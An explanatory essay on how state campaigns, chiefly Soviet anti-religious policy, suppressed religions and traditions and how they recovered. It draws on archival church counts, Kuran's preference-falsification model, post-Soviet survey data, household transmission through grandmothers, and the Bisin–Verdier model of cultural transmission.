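# Recovery of suppressed religions and traditions after state cultural engineering

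## What states did to religions and traditions, and how recovery is measured

State cultural engineering is a government's planned attempt to change what a population believes, practises or speaks. Campaigns have targeted religions, languages and single ceremonies. Most combine suppression, which removes a practice, with substitution, which offers an official replacement.

The Soviet Union spent seventy years trying to turn a religious population into an atheist one, in one of the longest and best documented campaigns of state cultural engineering. During China's Cultural Revolution (1966–1976), Red Guards wrecked temples and the authorities shut down public worship. East Germany's ruling party, in power from 1949 to 1989, removed religious teaching from schools and promoted a secular youth ceremony to rival church confirmation. Canada outlawed the potlatch, a ceremony of feasting and gift-giving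 among First Nations of the Pacific coast, from 1885 to 1951. Iran's rulers after the 1979 revolution instead imposed religion, using law, schools and broadcasting to make people live by the state's version of Shia Islam.

Some religions and traditions that governments banned came back within a few years of the ban's end, some came back changed, and some never returned. The reasons for these differences bear on whether influence exercised through AI systems would be harder to undo.

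### The tools of suppression

A tradition lasts as long as it has carriers, meaning the people, households, objects and institutions through which it passes to the next generation. Most tools of suppression target these carriers, and the Soviet state used nearly all of these tools.

Clergy were the easiest carriers of religion for the state to find. *Quantifying Religious Oppression* (Dickinson, 2000), which relies largely on figures from the Soviet archives, puts the number of Russian Orthodox clergy at 66,140 before the revolution and 6,376 on the eve of the Second World War. Records from Ul'yanovsk list 53 executions of priests in 1937 and 192 in 1938, compared with fewer than ten in each earlier year on record. From 1929 the state also kept the remaining priests off the collective farms, took away their social security rights and taxed their income at 75 per cent. Dickinson thinks that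 a congregation recovered less easily from losing its priest than from losing its church, since believers without a building could still meet in a private house. If that is right, the clergy figures are a better guide to the chances of later recovery than the better-known church figures.

*Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia* (Froese 2004) describes how officials also melted down church bells for the metal, turned the Kazan Cathedral in Leningrad into a museum of religion and atheism, and built a Moscow metro station from the stones of a monastery. Activists campaigned against the icons that Orthodox families kept at home. In one drive, they spread a rumor that kissing icons was transmitting syphilis throughout the countryside.

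Private belief stayed legal throughout, so the bans applied to religious acts. Under a Soviet law of April 1929, a group of at least twenty believers had to register with the authorities and take full responsibility for their church building. Preachers could speak only in districts where they were registered. The government also broke up the seven-day week, which made Sunday an ordinary working day for most people, and it made work compulsory on 25 and 26 December, which it named the Days of Industrialization. Large numbers of workers still skipped their shifts on feast days, with reports of this as late as 1937.

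The schools taught atheism even in unrelated subjects. Froese quotes a grammar book that had pupils recite that the mullah reads prayers for money and does not understand them. For homework, teachers sometimes told children to convert one family member to atheism.

Career penalties are harder to document, because a person who hides a belief to keep a job leaves little trace. A Soviet survey of 60,000 people in the Voronezh region in the 1960s found that 31 per cent of unskilled farm workers were believers, compared with 3 per cent of white-collar workers and none of the technical specialists. Educated people may have stopped believing, but they may also have had more to lose by admitting belief.

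The official replacement was "scientific atheism", a doctrine with its own lecturers, societies and eventually its own weddings and coming-of-age ceremonies.

Under Nikita Khrushchev the Soviet state stopped killing priests and turned to paperwork and taxes. Ptashinsky (2024) traces this shift in *The struggle for the preservation of parish churches during the anti-religious campaign*, using the files of the state council that supervised the church. An instruction of spring 1959 told local officials to pick out the weakest parishes, keep permanent priests from being appointed to them and let them "self-liquidate". It forbade crude methods that would make the policy obvious. Local people often refused to hand over the church keys. Around Kostroma, on the upper Volga, believers carried icons out of the closed churches and set up chapels at home, so households kept up the tradition in place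 of the parish.

### Counting churches

The usual measure of the campaign is the number of working Orthodox churches. Froese reprints a series that Powell published in 1975, before Western scholars could use the archives. Several figures in that series now need correcting.

| Year | Older series (Froese, from Powell) | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 54,000 | 54,174 (Dickinson) |
| 1928 | 39,000 | over 30,000 (Dickinson, from Tsypin) |
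| 1941 | 4,200 | 8,296 in 1940 (Dickinson, from Odintsov) |
| 1945 | 16,000 | – |
| 1948 | 15,000 | – |
| 1958 | 17,500 | 13,413 (Davis) |
| 1966 | 7,500 | 7,500 (Davis) |

The church counts for 1914 and 1940 cover different territories. The 1914 figure is for the whole Russian Empire, of which Russia proper had 38,220 churches. The figures around 1940 are for a Soviet Union that had just annexed territory under its pact with Germany, and nobody is sure how many churches came with the new land. Dickinson sets Odintsov's 8,296 parishes beside an estimate by another historian, Tsypin, of 4,500, "almost all in the western areas". The archival series for Russia within its own boundaries is much easier to compare across years. It shows 39,530 churches in 1917, 14,090 in 1936, 3,617 in 1938 and 950 in 1940, a loss of 97.6 per cent. Losses also varied widely by region. In 1936 the Ivanovo region,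 a traditional centre of Orthodoxy, still had 61 per cent of its pre-revolutionary churches open, while Saratov had 6 per cent.

The older series also appears to overstate the number of churches in 1958. Davis (1991), in *The Number of Orthodox Churches before and after the Khrushchev Antireligious Drive*, found 13,413 registered churches for that year in the council's own files. This is consistent with an official's statement to the patriarch in February 1959 that the church had 13,000 parishes. Western historians had believed there were 20,000 to 25,000 churches in the 1950s, according to *The Russian Orthodox Church* (1996), a journal article that puts the number at 13,000 to 14,000. New openings can't plausibly explain the older series' rise from 15,000 to 17,500 churches. Stalin tolerated the church from 1943, when he wanted it to support patriotism at home and influence abroad, but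 his government let no churches open from the autumn of 1948 until his death in 1953, as Shkarovskii (2009) shows in *Stalin's Religious Policy and the Russian Orthodox Church, 1943–1953*. Registrations nationwide were 36 in 1955, 30 in 1956 and 4 in 1957. Using the corrected 1958 figure, about 44 per cent of churches were lost between 1958 and 1966, compared with the 57 per cent implied by the older series.

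Church counts also depend on what a register includes. Davis explains that Soviet officials defined a church as a consecrated building with a priest and a registered congregation of at least twenty people. In Moldavia, the 1946 rolls listed 590 active churches and prayer houses but left out about 350 inactive ones. Some registered churches had no priest. A Chronicle of Current Events, the web edition of a dissident bulletin, reports in *Religion in the USSR* (2021) that an official lecture in May 1976 gave figures of 5,900 priests for 7,500 churches. Registers could also include people who belonged to another church. In 1958 a third of all registered Orthodox churches were in western Ukraine. Across most of that region, by one official's count, Greek Catholic priests had outnumbered Orthodox ones nine to one before the Soviet state forced their church into the Orthodox one after the war.

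Soviet registers mainly showed how many churches officials allowed. In 1956, believers in the Russian republic alone filed 1,673 applications to open churches, while the whole Soviet Union registered 30. A jump in the number of churches after a ban ends may therefore mean that people have returned to religion, or only that officials have started approving long-standing requests.

### Counting atheists

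The Soviet state measured its success by membership in the League of Militant Atheists (also translated as the League of the Militant Godless), a nominally independent society founded in the mid-1920s to spread unbelief. The League claimed 87,000 members in 1926, 500,000 in 1929 and 5.67 million in 1932.

The last figure is very hard to believe. The Communist Party, which offered its members far more, had 1.77 million at the time. Peris writes in *League of the Militant Godless* that only a fraction of the League's members paid dues, and that many never knew they had joined because a local official had sent in a list of names. Few people read its publications, and its debates with clergymen in the 1920s went so badly that the authorities stopped them. The League fell apart when the Party withdrew its material support. *Anti-God in Russia*, a press report sent from Moscow in March 1937, gives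 an official fall from 5 million members in 1933 to under 2 million. Another official figure, for 1941, is 3.5 million, which makes all of these figures harder to trust.

Peris gives the League almost no credit for the secularization of those decades, which he attributes mainly to church closures and the arrest of priests, and partly to the growth of cities and industry. He also argues that the regime came to treat the League's visible existence as proof that atheism was spreading, although membership did not show what people believed. People who count churches after a revival can similarly mistake the number of churches for a measure of belief.

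### How belief passes on

Two channels matter most for whether a suppressed tradition can come back. Vertical transmission is learning a belief from one's family, and oblique transmission is learning it from teachers, media and other adults. The Soviet state took over the oblique channel almost completely, so any religious instruction a child received had to happen at home. The homework about converting a relative was an attempt to bring the school's message into the family.

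Change that comes through children is slow because it spreads by cohort replacement, in which older generations die and differently raised ones take their place. In a hypothetical country with three adult generations of equal size, 80 per cent of the oldest believe in God, 50 per cent of the middle one and 20 per cent of the youngest, so the national figure is 50 per cent. Thirty years later, the oldest generation has died and a new one has grown up in which 20 per cent believe. The shares are now 50, 20 and 20 per cent, and the national figure has fallen to 30 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

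Growth rates help distinguish kinds of recovery. If a religion doubles its following within five years of a ban's end, births and deaths cannot explain the growth. Living adults must have changed what they believe, what they do, or what they are willing to admit.

### Belonging, believing and behaving

Sociologists of religion distinguish belonging (identifying with a religion), believing (holding its beliefs) and behaving (practising it). The three can change separately, so each needs its own measure. Bolshevik theory assumed that they would change together. *Dreams of Secularization* (Froese 2008) reports that party leaders expected belief to disappear by itself once the institutions had gone. Yet in the 1937 Soviet census, when most churches had already closed, 56 per cent of the population still called themselves believers.

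In post-communist Russia, many more people identify with a religion than practise it. Around 2018 some 71 per cent of Russians identified as Orthodox, whereas in 1991 about two-thirds had claimed no religion. But only 6 per cent went to church weekly and 17 per cent prayed daily, according to Zubovich's *Russia's Journey from Orthodoxy to Atheism, and Back Again*, a review of Victoria Smolkin's history of Soviet atheism. Russia had gone through a great revival in religious identity while remaining one of the more secular countries in Europe in practice.

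Froese notes that Russian church attendance was already low by European standards in the nineteenth century, so the 6 per cent figure does not reflect Soviet damage alone. Measures of religious belonging are also easy to inflate. Some assign religion by ethnicity, and *Statistics on Religion in Russia* points out that this method counts hundreds of thousands of Protestants, atheists and Old Believers (whose forebears broke with the official church in the seventeenth century) as Orthodox.

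### What the sources can show

A census taken under threat is most useful as a minimum count of believers. In 1937 believers had good reason to lie and unbelievers had almost none, and Dickinson mentions evidence that the authorities identified and recorded believers' answers. Lying of this kind is called preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social or legal pressure.

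Official surveys have the same weakness, and the people who ran them also had conflicting jobs. Soviet sociologists of religion had to find out how religious people were and also propose ways of making them atheists, a contradiction that Klimova and Molostova document from party archives in *"Scientific Atheism" in Action*. The Voronezh survey put believers at 22 per cent and "active atheists" at 12 per cent. Froese calculates that 12 per cent of the whole country would have meant some 29 million people campaigning for atheism, at a time when the official atheist society had 1.8 million members, though a single region need not match the country. He prefers an estimate that about half the Soviet population were believers, but it came from religious groups, which had an interest of their own.

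Surveys that rely on memory avoid the problem of fear because people answer after the danger has passed. Froese reproduces a reconstruction by the economist Laurence Iannaccone, who used a survey from around 1990 that asked Russians how often they and their parents had gone to church when the respondents were children. Attendance fell steeply in the late 1920s and then declined slowly until 1985. By 1970 only 4 per cent of parents attended, and the children came along in just half of those families. In Western Europe children went at least as often as their parents, so the Russian figures suggest that parents were shielding their children and that vertical transmission was failing, at least in public. The overall trend is more reliable than any single value, and the early figures are the weakest because only people who lived to about seventy could describe the 1920s, and they were recalling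 their parents' habits six decades later.

Fieldwork and eyewitness reports are the only sources that show what happens inside religious gatherings. A Mennonite who visited the Soviet Union in 1970 described birthday parties that served as Sunday schools, and choir practices that were really youth meetings, with a long meditation in the middle. Neither would appear in a register or a survey. But such a visitor meets only congregations that still exist and are willing to receive guests, and cannot know how many others have stopped meeting.

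## Concealed belief and the return of religion in Russia

Some people who join a religion after a ban ends may have believed in it all along. The economist Timur Kuran gave the best-known account of preference falsification, in which people hide their real views, and of why they sometimes stop hiding them all at once. He wanted to explain why revolutions surprise even their own leaders. Froese later suggested that the same idea could explain the return of religion in Russia.

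### How hidden views come into the open

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, separates a person's private preference, the position they would take in a secret ballot, from their public preference, the position they take in front of others. Public preference depends on reputation and integrity. Reputation covers the rewards and punishments for being known to hold a view. The rewards of joining a side grow with its size, because its members give one another company and support. Integrity matters because people suffer when they misstate their views, and suffer more the larger the misstatement.

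In Kuran's account, people deciding whether to speak weigh only what they personally gain or lose, because one person's voice is too small to change the country.

The model puts the government's position at 0 on a scale and the opposition's at 1. A woman's private preference is *x*, and *S* is the share of people she expects to support the opposition openly. Her two options are worth:

- supporting the government: *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)
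- supporting the opposition: *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*)

Here *f* and *F* are the reputational rewards on each side, and *N* is the value of honesty, which is highest when her statement matches her private view. As *S* rises, the reward for supporting the government falls and the reward for supporting the opposition grows. She changes sides in public once *S* passes the value at which the two sums are equal. The stronger her private opposition, the lower that value.

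The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) had already called this tipping point a threshold. Writing about riots, he defined it as the proportion of a group that a person must see join before joining too. Instigators, who will riot even if no one else does, have a threshold of zero.

Two hypothetical villages show how much small differences in thresholds can matter. Each has ten people, who all believe in God but pretend not to. Each person's threshold, listed below, is how many of the other nine must worship openly before that person will.

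| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First village | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Second village | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

At the start nobody in either village worships openly, because nobody has a threshold of zero. A survey would find ten atheists in each. Then A retires in the first village. She no longer has a job to lose, so her threshold falls from 1 to 0 and she goes to church. B needed one companion and follows her. C now sees two churchgoers, D sees three, and so on up to J, who needed all nine others. The whole village now worships openly, although nobody's beliefs have changed.

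In the second village, A also retires and B follows her. Then the process stops, because C and D each need to see three churchgoers and there are only two. A credible report that three villagers were worshipping openly would restart it. C and D would join them, making four, and the rest would follow.

This is why outsiders misjudge such societies. Sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. In *Now out of Never* (1991, put online in 2011), Kuran applied the argument to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their dislike of communism had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

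Kuran also shows that a rise in private discontent cannot start a cascade by itself. As long as penalties are heavy enough to keep even the boldest people quiet, private views can change greatly without any public sign. By the same logic, belief in God could have grown for years in the Soviet Union without showing up in surveys.

The 1989 model takes private preferences as given, so it can explain why people reveal a belief but not why they acquire or lose one. According to the publisher's summary of Kuran's 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, reprinted in the blog post *politics i am told i should read* (2021), falsification also distorts public discussion and therefore what people know. If an arrangement lasts long enough, people who at first only pretended to accept it may come to accept it. Seventy years of hiding a religion could therefore destroy it, since children who never hear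 it defended may never come to believe in it.

### Two Soviet counts of believers

Emelian Yaroslavsky, who led the League of Militant Atheists, came up with the religious question in the 1937 census to show how much the League had achieved. The League had planned to make Soviet society entirely secular by that year, but Froese reports that just over 56 per cent of people admitted to being believers. Officials soon abandoned the analysis, and no later Soviet census asked about religion.

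Only crude results survive. Pew Research Center's *Religious Belief and National Belonging in Central and Eastern Europe* (2017) puts the number of believers at 55 million. That number and the percentage of believers together imply a base of about 98 million people, well short of the whole Soviet population, so the percentage presumably covers only those old enough to answer. Pew, too, allows for an undercount.

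Froese calls the result a dramatic drop from 1900, when nearly everyone in the same territory counted as religious. But the Tsarist state backed one church and restricted its rivals, so the 1900 figure also reflects state pressure, in favour of religion. Belief probably fell by less than 44 points.

If the state had published the census, believers would have learned that they were a majority. In Kuran's terms, this is the kind of news that would restart the process in the second village. Instead, the state withheld the results, which marked a turning point towards harsher treatment of believers. Yaroslavsky called for the extermination of "several hundred reactionary zealots of religion".

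The Voronezh survey came about thirty years later. Froese got its figure of 22 per cent believers by adding two groups that the Soviet researchers counted separately, the convinced and the wavering. He dates the survey to 1965–67 in one place and 1966–69 in another.

Belief varied even more with schooling than with occupation. Among illiterate respondents, 69 per cent were believers, compared with 26 per cent of those with primary schooling, 1 per cent of those with secondary schooling and none of those with more. Fear for a career may explain part of the gap, as it may with occupation, but so may age, since older villagers had spent less time in school and had grown up before the worst of the campaign.

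Froese gives two versions of his preferred independent estimate, which is for 1970. In the text he puts believers at 52 per cent of the Soviet population, but his table lists 48 per cent as religious and 52 per cent as nonreligious, so the numbers are probably swapped in one of them. Both figures are more than double the Voronezh result. If concealment explained the whole gap, more than half of Voronezh's believers would have been hiding their faith. That share is almost certainly too high, because the estimate covers the whole Soviet Union, including its Muslim republics and western Ukraine, and Voronezh is a single Russian region.

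### A revival that began before the collapse

The historian Victoria Smolkin argues that the religious revival started before 1991 and that the state's atheist institutions contributed to it. As Zubovich summarizes her book, Soviet officials came to see indifference as a bigger problem than religion. Their campaigns had produced many people who had little belief in anything, including communism.

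In 1988, a thousand years after medieval Rus converted to Christianity, Mikhail Gorbachev welcomed the Orthodox Church back into public life. Atheist organizations were encouraged to find common ground with it. The House of Scientific Atheism became the House of Spiritual Heritage, and the formerly atheist journal *Science and Religion* began to publish religious views.

This makes Russia a difficult test of Kuran's model. In the first village a single retirement sets off the change, whereas the Soviet state made open belief less risky for everyone at about the same time. People could declare their belief without waiting for their neighbours to do so, so a rapid rise in open religion after 1988 need not have been a cascade.

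Smolkin's evidence, as Zubovich presents it, is mostly about institutions. It shows that officials changed course, but not what ordinary people believed. Pew Research Center treats it as an open question whether the return to religion began before 1989, because reliable data from the communist period barely exist. In its 2015–16 survey, only 15 per cent of Russians remembered the country of the 1970s and 1980s as very or somewhat religious, while 55 per cent described present-day Russia that way. Those memories would not capture belief that people had hidden from their neighbours.

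### Disclosure or new belief?

In 1991 the International Social Survey Program carried out the first good survey, questioning 2,964 Russian speakers in Russia. Andrew Greeley, a Catholic priest and sociologist, analysed the answers and reported "an astonishing revival". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Points to Religious Revival in Russia*, 9 per cent of respondents had grown up in the Orthodox Church and 29 per cent now belonged to it. A third of those who had once called themselves atheists now believed in God.

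At least 20 of those 29 percentage points therefore came from people who reported no Orthodox upbringing. Some may have had more religion at home than they mentioned, such as a grandmother who prayed in private. Others may have found faith as adults and kept quiet about it. Still, most of this growth is hard to describe as people returning to the church of their childhood.

The figure for former atheists is ambiguous because it counts people who once called themselves atheists, at a time when doing so was useful. Some of that third had changed their minds and others had only stopped pretending, but the survey does not distinguish between them.

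Differences by age are better evidence. About half of Russians under 25 believed in life after death, as did half of those over 65, but only a third of the people in between. If the revival were mainly people disclosing beliefs they had hidden, the biggest rise should have come among those of working age, who had careers to protect, but they were the least likely to believe. Soviet schooling and working life had probably made many of them real unbelievers. They may still have been careful in 1991, but an anonymous question about the afterlife was fairly safe by then.

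The strongest evidence for new belief comes from the young. Anyone under 25 in 1991 had received most or all of their schooling under official atheism, yet a third of the men in this group were new believers. Greeley wrote that new believers were especially likely to be young and to have had a decisive experience that led them to faith. Concealment is a plausible explanation for belief among the over-65s, because some had learned their religion before the worst of the persecution.

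Greeley admitted that some of the revival might be "a political statement", though he thought it was essentially religious. Some commentators expected the revival to fade within five years.

A Pew analysis of the same survey programme found that the Orthodox share of Russian adults rose from 31 per cent in 1991 to 72 per cent in 2008, while the share with no religion fell from 61 to 18 per cent. Generational change can account for only part of this. Suppose that a third of the adults of 1991 had died by 2008, that they had been Orthodox at the average rate, and that all the younger adults who replaced them called themselves Orthodox. The national share would then be two-thirds of 31 plus one-third of 100, or about 54 per cent. Even on these generous assumptions, at least 18 points of the rise must come from people who were already adults in 1991 and changed their answer.

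The timing also counts against disclosure as the main cause. Hidden believers should come forward soon after the penalties end, and the Soviet state had ceased to exist by the end of 1991. Yet in the European Social Survey, the Orthodox share levelled off only around 2006. People who first called themselves Orthodox ten years after the danger had passed were probably not revealing a belief they had long hidden. Froese suggests that the size of the revivals could measure how much belief Soviet citizens had hidden, but for Russia that would greatly overstate the amount.

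Many people do, however, seem to have faked atheism in public. Froese puts atheists at less than a quarter of Russians under communism, even on the most generous estimate, and at about 5 per cent afterwards. In 1991 far more than 5 per cent had no religion. Much of what the Soviet state had counted as atheism may have been indifference, which fits Smolkin's account of officials worried about indifference.

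### How deep the revival goes

Identification with Orthodoxy rose much faster than practice, as the survey series that Pew brings together show.

| Measure | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Identify as Orthodox | 31% (1991) | 72% (2008) |
| No religion | 61% (1991) | 18% (2008) |
| Attend church monthly, among those with a religion | 11% (1993) | 12% (2007) |

Pew interprets the last row as evidence that practice stayed flat. But Pew's wording suggests that the row counts only people with a religion, a group that roughly doubled. If it does, monthly churchgoers rose from about 4 per cent of all adults to about 10 per cent. This is a rough calculation, because the attendance and identity figures come from different surveys, and the share of people with a religion may have changed considerably between 1991 and 1993. It does suggest that the new Orthodox were about as observant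 as the old ones, and that neither group was very observant.

The share of Russians who say they are Orthodox also depends on the wording of the question. Pew and the International Social Survey Program ask people what their religion is, if any, and show them a list. The European Social Survey first asks whether they have a religion, then asks those who say yes which one. The two-step question put Orthodox Christians at 40 to 50 per cent of Russians between 2006 and 2012, while the list put them at 72 per cent in 2008. Pew attributes the difference at least partly to wording. If that is right, perhaps a quarter of Russians would pick "Orthodox" from a list but would not say they have a religion if asked that first.

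Other measures of religious depth are low. Pew's 2015–16 survey gives the same figures as Zubovich, 71 per cent Orthodox and 6 per cent attending weekly, but the 6 per cent is a share of the Orthodox, or about 4 per cent of all adults. WWRN's *Eastern Europe's patriotic faith*, a press article on the survey, adds that only 15 per cent of Russians called religion very important in their lives, while 57 per cent thought being Orthodox was important to being "truly Russian". About a quarter of Russia's Muslims, and a similar share of Russians without a religion, agreed. For many people, "Orthodox" seems to describe a nationality at least as much as a faith.

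Greece, an Orthodox country that never had a communist government, helps to show how much of Russia's low church attendance the Soviet Union caused. In Greece, 17 per cent of Orthodox Christians attend weekly, nearly three times the Russian share but far below the 45 per cent of Polish Catholics. Low attendance is therefore partly an Orthodox pattern. The difference between Greece and Russia is a better guide to Soviet damage than the Russian figure alone, though the two countries differ in many other ways.

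### Polling under patronage and war

The Pew figures describe Russia six years before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Applying them to 2025 or 2026 would mean assuming that people still answer such questions the same way, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

Kuran's model applies here too, but with the incentives reversed. In 1937 admitting to religion was dangerous. Under Vladimir Putin the state has embraced the Orthodox Church. Zubovich notes that Putin presented Russia's intervention in Syria as a defence of Christians, and that the Church supported it as a "holy war". Calling oneself Orthodox now carries no risk and may signal loyalty. The 56 per cent recorded in 1937 was therefore close to a minimum, whereas the 71 per cent recorded in 2015–16 is better read as a maximum. People under this kind of pressure would also tend to exaggerate how often they attend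 church, so true weekly attendance may be even lower than 6 per cent.

There were signs of this pressure before 2022. The article carried by WWRN notes that only 36 per cent of Russians told Pew that abortion should be legal in all or most cases, though it is widely practised in Russia. It suggests that Russians feel some pressure to give conservative answers on such questions.

The war in Ukraine has probably made Russian polls on religion less reliable. Russian law now punishes public criticism of the army, and Patriarch Kirill, the head of the Russian Orthodox Church, has openly supported the invasion. A question about being Orthodox can therefore sound like a question about loyalty. Some of the people most likely to answer differently have left the country, and others may refuse to be interviewed, so samples lean towards people comfortable with the official view. If more people identify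 as Orthodox in a wartime poll, they could be seeking comfort in religion or afraid to answer otherwise, or the mix of people who agree to answer could have changed. A fall would be more informative, because it would run against the pressure to identify as Orthodox.

Researchers can reduce the problem with a list experiment. They show half the respondents three harmless statements and ask how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I do not believe in God". If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.9, about 40 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. The method needs large samples and still depends on people trusting that their answers are anonymous. Counting churchgoers on an ordinary Sunday doesn't depend on trust, but it measures only behaviour.

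## Grandmothers, households and the passing on of belief

Hidden beliefs die with the people who hold them, so a religion could outlast a seventy-year ban only if somebody taught it to children who had never seen people practise it openly. In the Soviet Union, the teacher was usually a relative, and very often a grandmother.

After the state closed churches and mosques, lay people took over tasks that had belonged to the clergy and held some of the rites at home. The anthropologist Tamara Dragadze, who studied Georgia and Azerbaijan, called this the domestication of religion in a 1993 essay. She did not think people became less religious as a result. The survival of the rites is not enough to show whether she was right, because a family can keep a rite going for decades while understanding less and less of it.

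### Why the home was hard to police

Private belief stayed legal, so an old woman who prayed before an icon at home broke no law and appeared in no register. Officials could learn what she told her grandchildren only if someone in the family talked, most likely a child. Unlike the Chinese state, which has placed officials in Muslim homes in Xinjiang, they did not try to watch households from within.

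Homes were less private in Soviet cities, where several families often shared one flat and its kitchen, so neighbours could see who baked for Easter. In the Voronezh survey, 33 per cent of people in the countryside were believers, compared with 15 per cent in towns. Villagers probably also had less schooling, so housing can explain only part of the gap.

The penalties for religion in the later Soviet decades fell mostly on working life. Soviet women could generally retire at 55, and a pensioner had no promotion or university place to lose. In Kuran's terms, retirement lowered her threshold. Having a retired grandmother also helped the parents. If a manager asked about a baptism, they could say that she had arranged it while they were at work, which was believable because most mothers had jobs and grandmothers often looked after the children.

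In Voronezh 31 per cent of women were believers, compared with 11 per cent of men. The war had killed so many men that older people were disproportionately women, and men more often held jobs that required visible loyalty.

A religious Soviet grandmother who was 65 in 1980 had started school after the revolution, so she had learned her religion from her family or come to it as an adult. Waiting for elderly believers to die was a poor strategy because new ones could appear as each generation of women retired, though nobody measured how often this happened.

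In a master's thesis on Soviet dissidents, Sweek argues that religion and motherhood together gave them a moral authority based in the family, out of the state's reach. The thesis draws partly on interviews with Soviet emigrants, who were probably more hostile to the state than those who stayed.

### Baptisms, icons, food and funerals

Many Orthodox families filled a corner of the home with icons and prayed there daily, as Froese describes. Children who grew up with these corners learned, without being taught, that some objects were holy.

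Baptism was easy to keep secret. It takes under an hour, happens once and leaves no mark on the child, and the Orthodox Church allows a lay person to perform it in an emergency. Vladimir Putin has said that his mother had him baptised as a baby without telling his father, a Party member. The story was politically useful to Putin when he told it, but many Russians of his age tell similar ones.

Food customs were safer still. Families dyed eggs and baked a tall sweet loaf for Easter, and state bakeries sold much the same loaf as "spring cake". Officials could not tell from the cake whether a family believed in the resurrection, and the family's children could not always tell either.

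Even loyal families hesitated to refuse a dying mother a religious funeral. If no priest could come to the grave, relatives could take some earth to a working church for a priest to bless, then scatter it over the coffin or grave. Protestant congregations sent their best preachers and a good choir to funerals because unbelieving relatives would be there to listen, according to the Mennonite visitor of 1970 whom Froese quotes.

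In some places women went beyond household ritual. Among the Gagauz, a Turkish-speaking Orthodox minority in Soviet Moldavia, women responded to Khrushchev's campaign by joining an underground Orthodox movement called Archangelism.

Muslim Central Asia had a more formal arrangement than Russia, where a grandmother usually had only what she remembered. In Uzbekistan and neighbouring republics, women called *otins* taught girls to recite the Qur'an and led prayers at women's gatherings for births, marriages and deaths. Officials concentrated on mosques and male clergy, and otins needed neither a mosque nor a licence. They had often learned from their mothers or grandmothers and went on to train successors, so the region kept a line of recognized teachers. However, many otins and their pupils recited Arabic texts that they could not translate.

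Most of this evidence comes from ethnography and oral history, which overrepresent families that passed on their beliefs. People remember a grandmother who taught them a prayer, while families in which the grandmother kept quiet or the children took no notice have little to tell an interviewer.

### The Bisin–Verdier model

A simple model helps to show how long a religion can last on family teaching alone. The economists Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, supposed that a child first learns from a parent and, if that fails, copies an adult chosen at random from society. A child of believers then keeps the belief with probability

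*d* + (1 − *d*)*q*

where *d* is the family's chance of success and *q* is the share of believers among the adults the child might copy. If *d* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.8, the child keeps the belief with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

Bisin, Carvalho and Verdier (2020), in *Cultural Transmission and Religion*, apply the model to religious and secular families. Let *q* be the share of believers, *d*ᵢ the success rate of believing families and *d*ⱼ that of unbelieving families. Each parent has one child. In each generation:

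- believers lose *q*(1 − *d*ᵢ)(1 − *q*), the children of believers whose parents fail and who then copy an unbeliever
- believers gain (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*ⱼ)*q*, the children of unbelievers whose parents fail and who then copy a believer

Subtracting the losses from the gains gives

change in *q* = *q*(1 − *q*)(*d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ)

If half the population believes, and believing families pass on their views 30 per cent of the time and unbelieving families 60 per cent, the share of believers falls by 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3), or 7.5 points, in a generation. If both kinds of family succeed equally often, the share does not change, however low the rate. If the two rates stay fixed and unequal, the more successful group eventually becomes the whole population.

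Small religious minorities nevertheless survive for centuries. Bisin and Verdier explain this by letting parents choose *d*. Teaching a child takes time and effort, and it matters only if the child would otherwise copy someone from the other group. For a believing family the chance of that is 1 − *q*. Among children whose parents fail to teach them, one in ten will lose the belief when nine adults in ten believe, and nine in ten will lose it when only one adult in ten does. So parents have more reason to teach as their group shrinks.

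Believing parents raise their effort until (1 − *q*)Δᵢ equals the cost of a little more effort, where *q* is the share of believers in the population and Δᵢ measures how much these parents would mind having an unbelieving child. Unbelieving parents do the same with *q*Δⱼ, where Δⱼ measures how much they would mind having a believing child. If both groups face the same costs, the share of believers settles at Δᵢ/(Δᵢ + Δⱼ). If believers minded twice as much as unbelievers, they would end up as two-thirds of the population.

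The evidence that minorities try harder to pass on their beliefs is mixed. Bisin and colleagues cite a US study in which religious minorities used religious schools more when they made up a smaller share of the population. In another US study, covering 1972 to 1996, minorities taught their children more intensively and married within the group more often. In British research by Patacchini and Zenou, however, family and surroundings reinforced each other. If that pattern holds, a shrinking group loses parental effort as well as outside support.

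The model also leaves out punishment. Suppose the marginal burden of effort is *kd*, so that parents choose *d* = (1 − *q*)Δᵢ/*k*. If *q* falls from a half to zero, parents should double their effort. But if the state also doubles *k* by threatening their jobs, their effort stays the same. *k* rises much less for a retired grandmother, so a family could keep up its teaching by leaving it to her.

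### Three generations without outside help

In the model, *q* is both the share of believers in the population and their share among the adults whom children copy. A state that runs the schools and the broadcasters can make these shares differ. Half the adults in a Soviet town might have believed in God while every teacher and radio presenter taught that God did not exist.

In the extreme case, none of a child's outside models hold the belief (*q* = 0), and the child keeps it with probability *d*. If *d* is 0.6, the share of believers falls to 60 per cent after one generation, 36 per cent after two and 22 per cent after three generations, roughly the length of Soviet rule.

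If a child has two carriers of a belief, a mother and a grandmother, and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of passing it on, both fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The child therefore keeps the belief 64 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with one good teacher. The table assumes that every believing family has the same carriers in each generation.

| Carriers in each family | After one generation | After two | After three |
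|---|---|---|---|
| One, succeeding 60% of the time | 60% | 36% | 22% |
| Two, each succeeding 40% of the time | 64% | 41% | 26% |
| One at 60% and one at 40% | 76% | 58% | 44% |

In practice, carriers of a belief are not independent. A mother and a grandmother in one flat shared the same fears, and the mother could tell her child to ignore the grandmother. The advantage of having more than one carrier shrinks the more often they fail together, and disappears if they always do.

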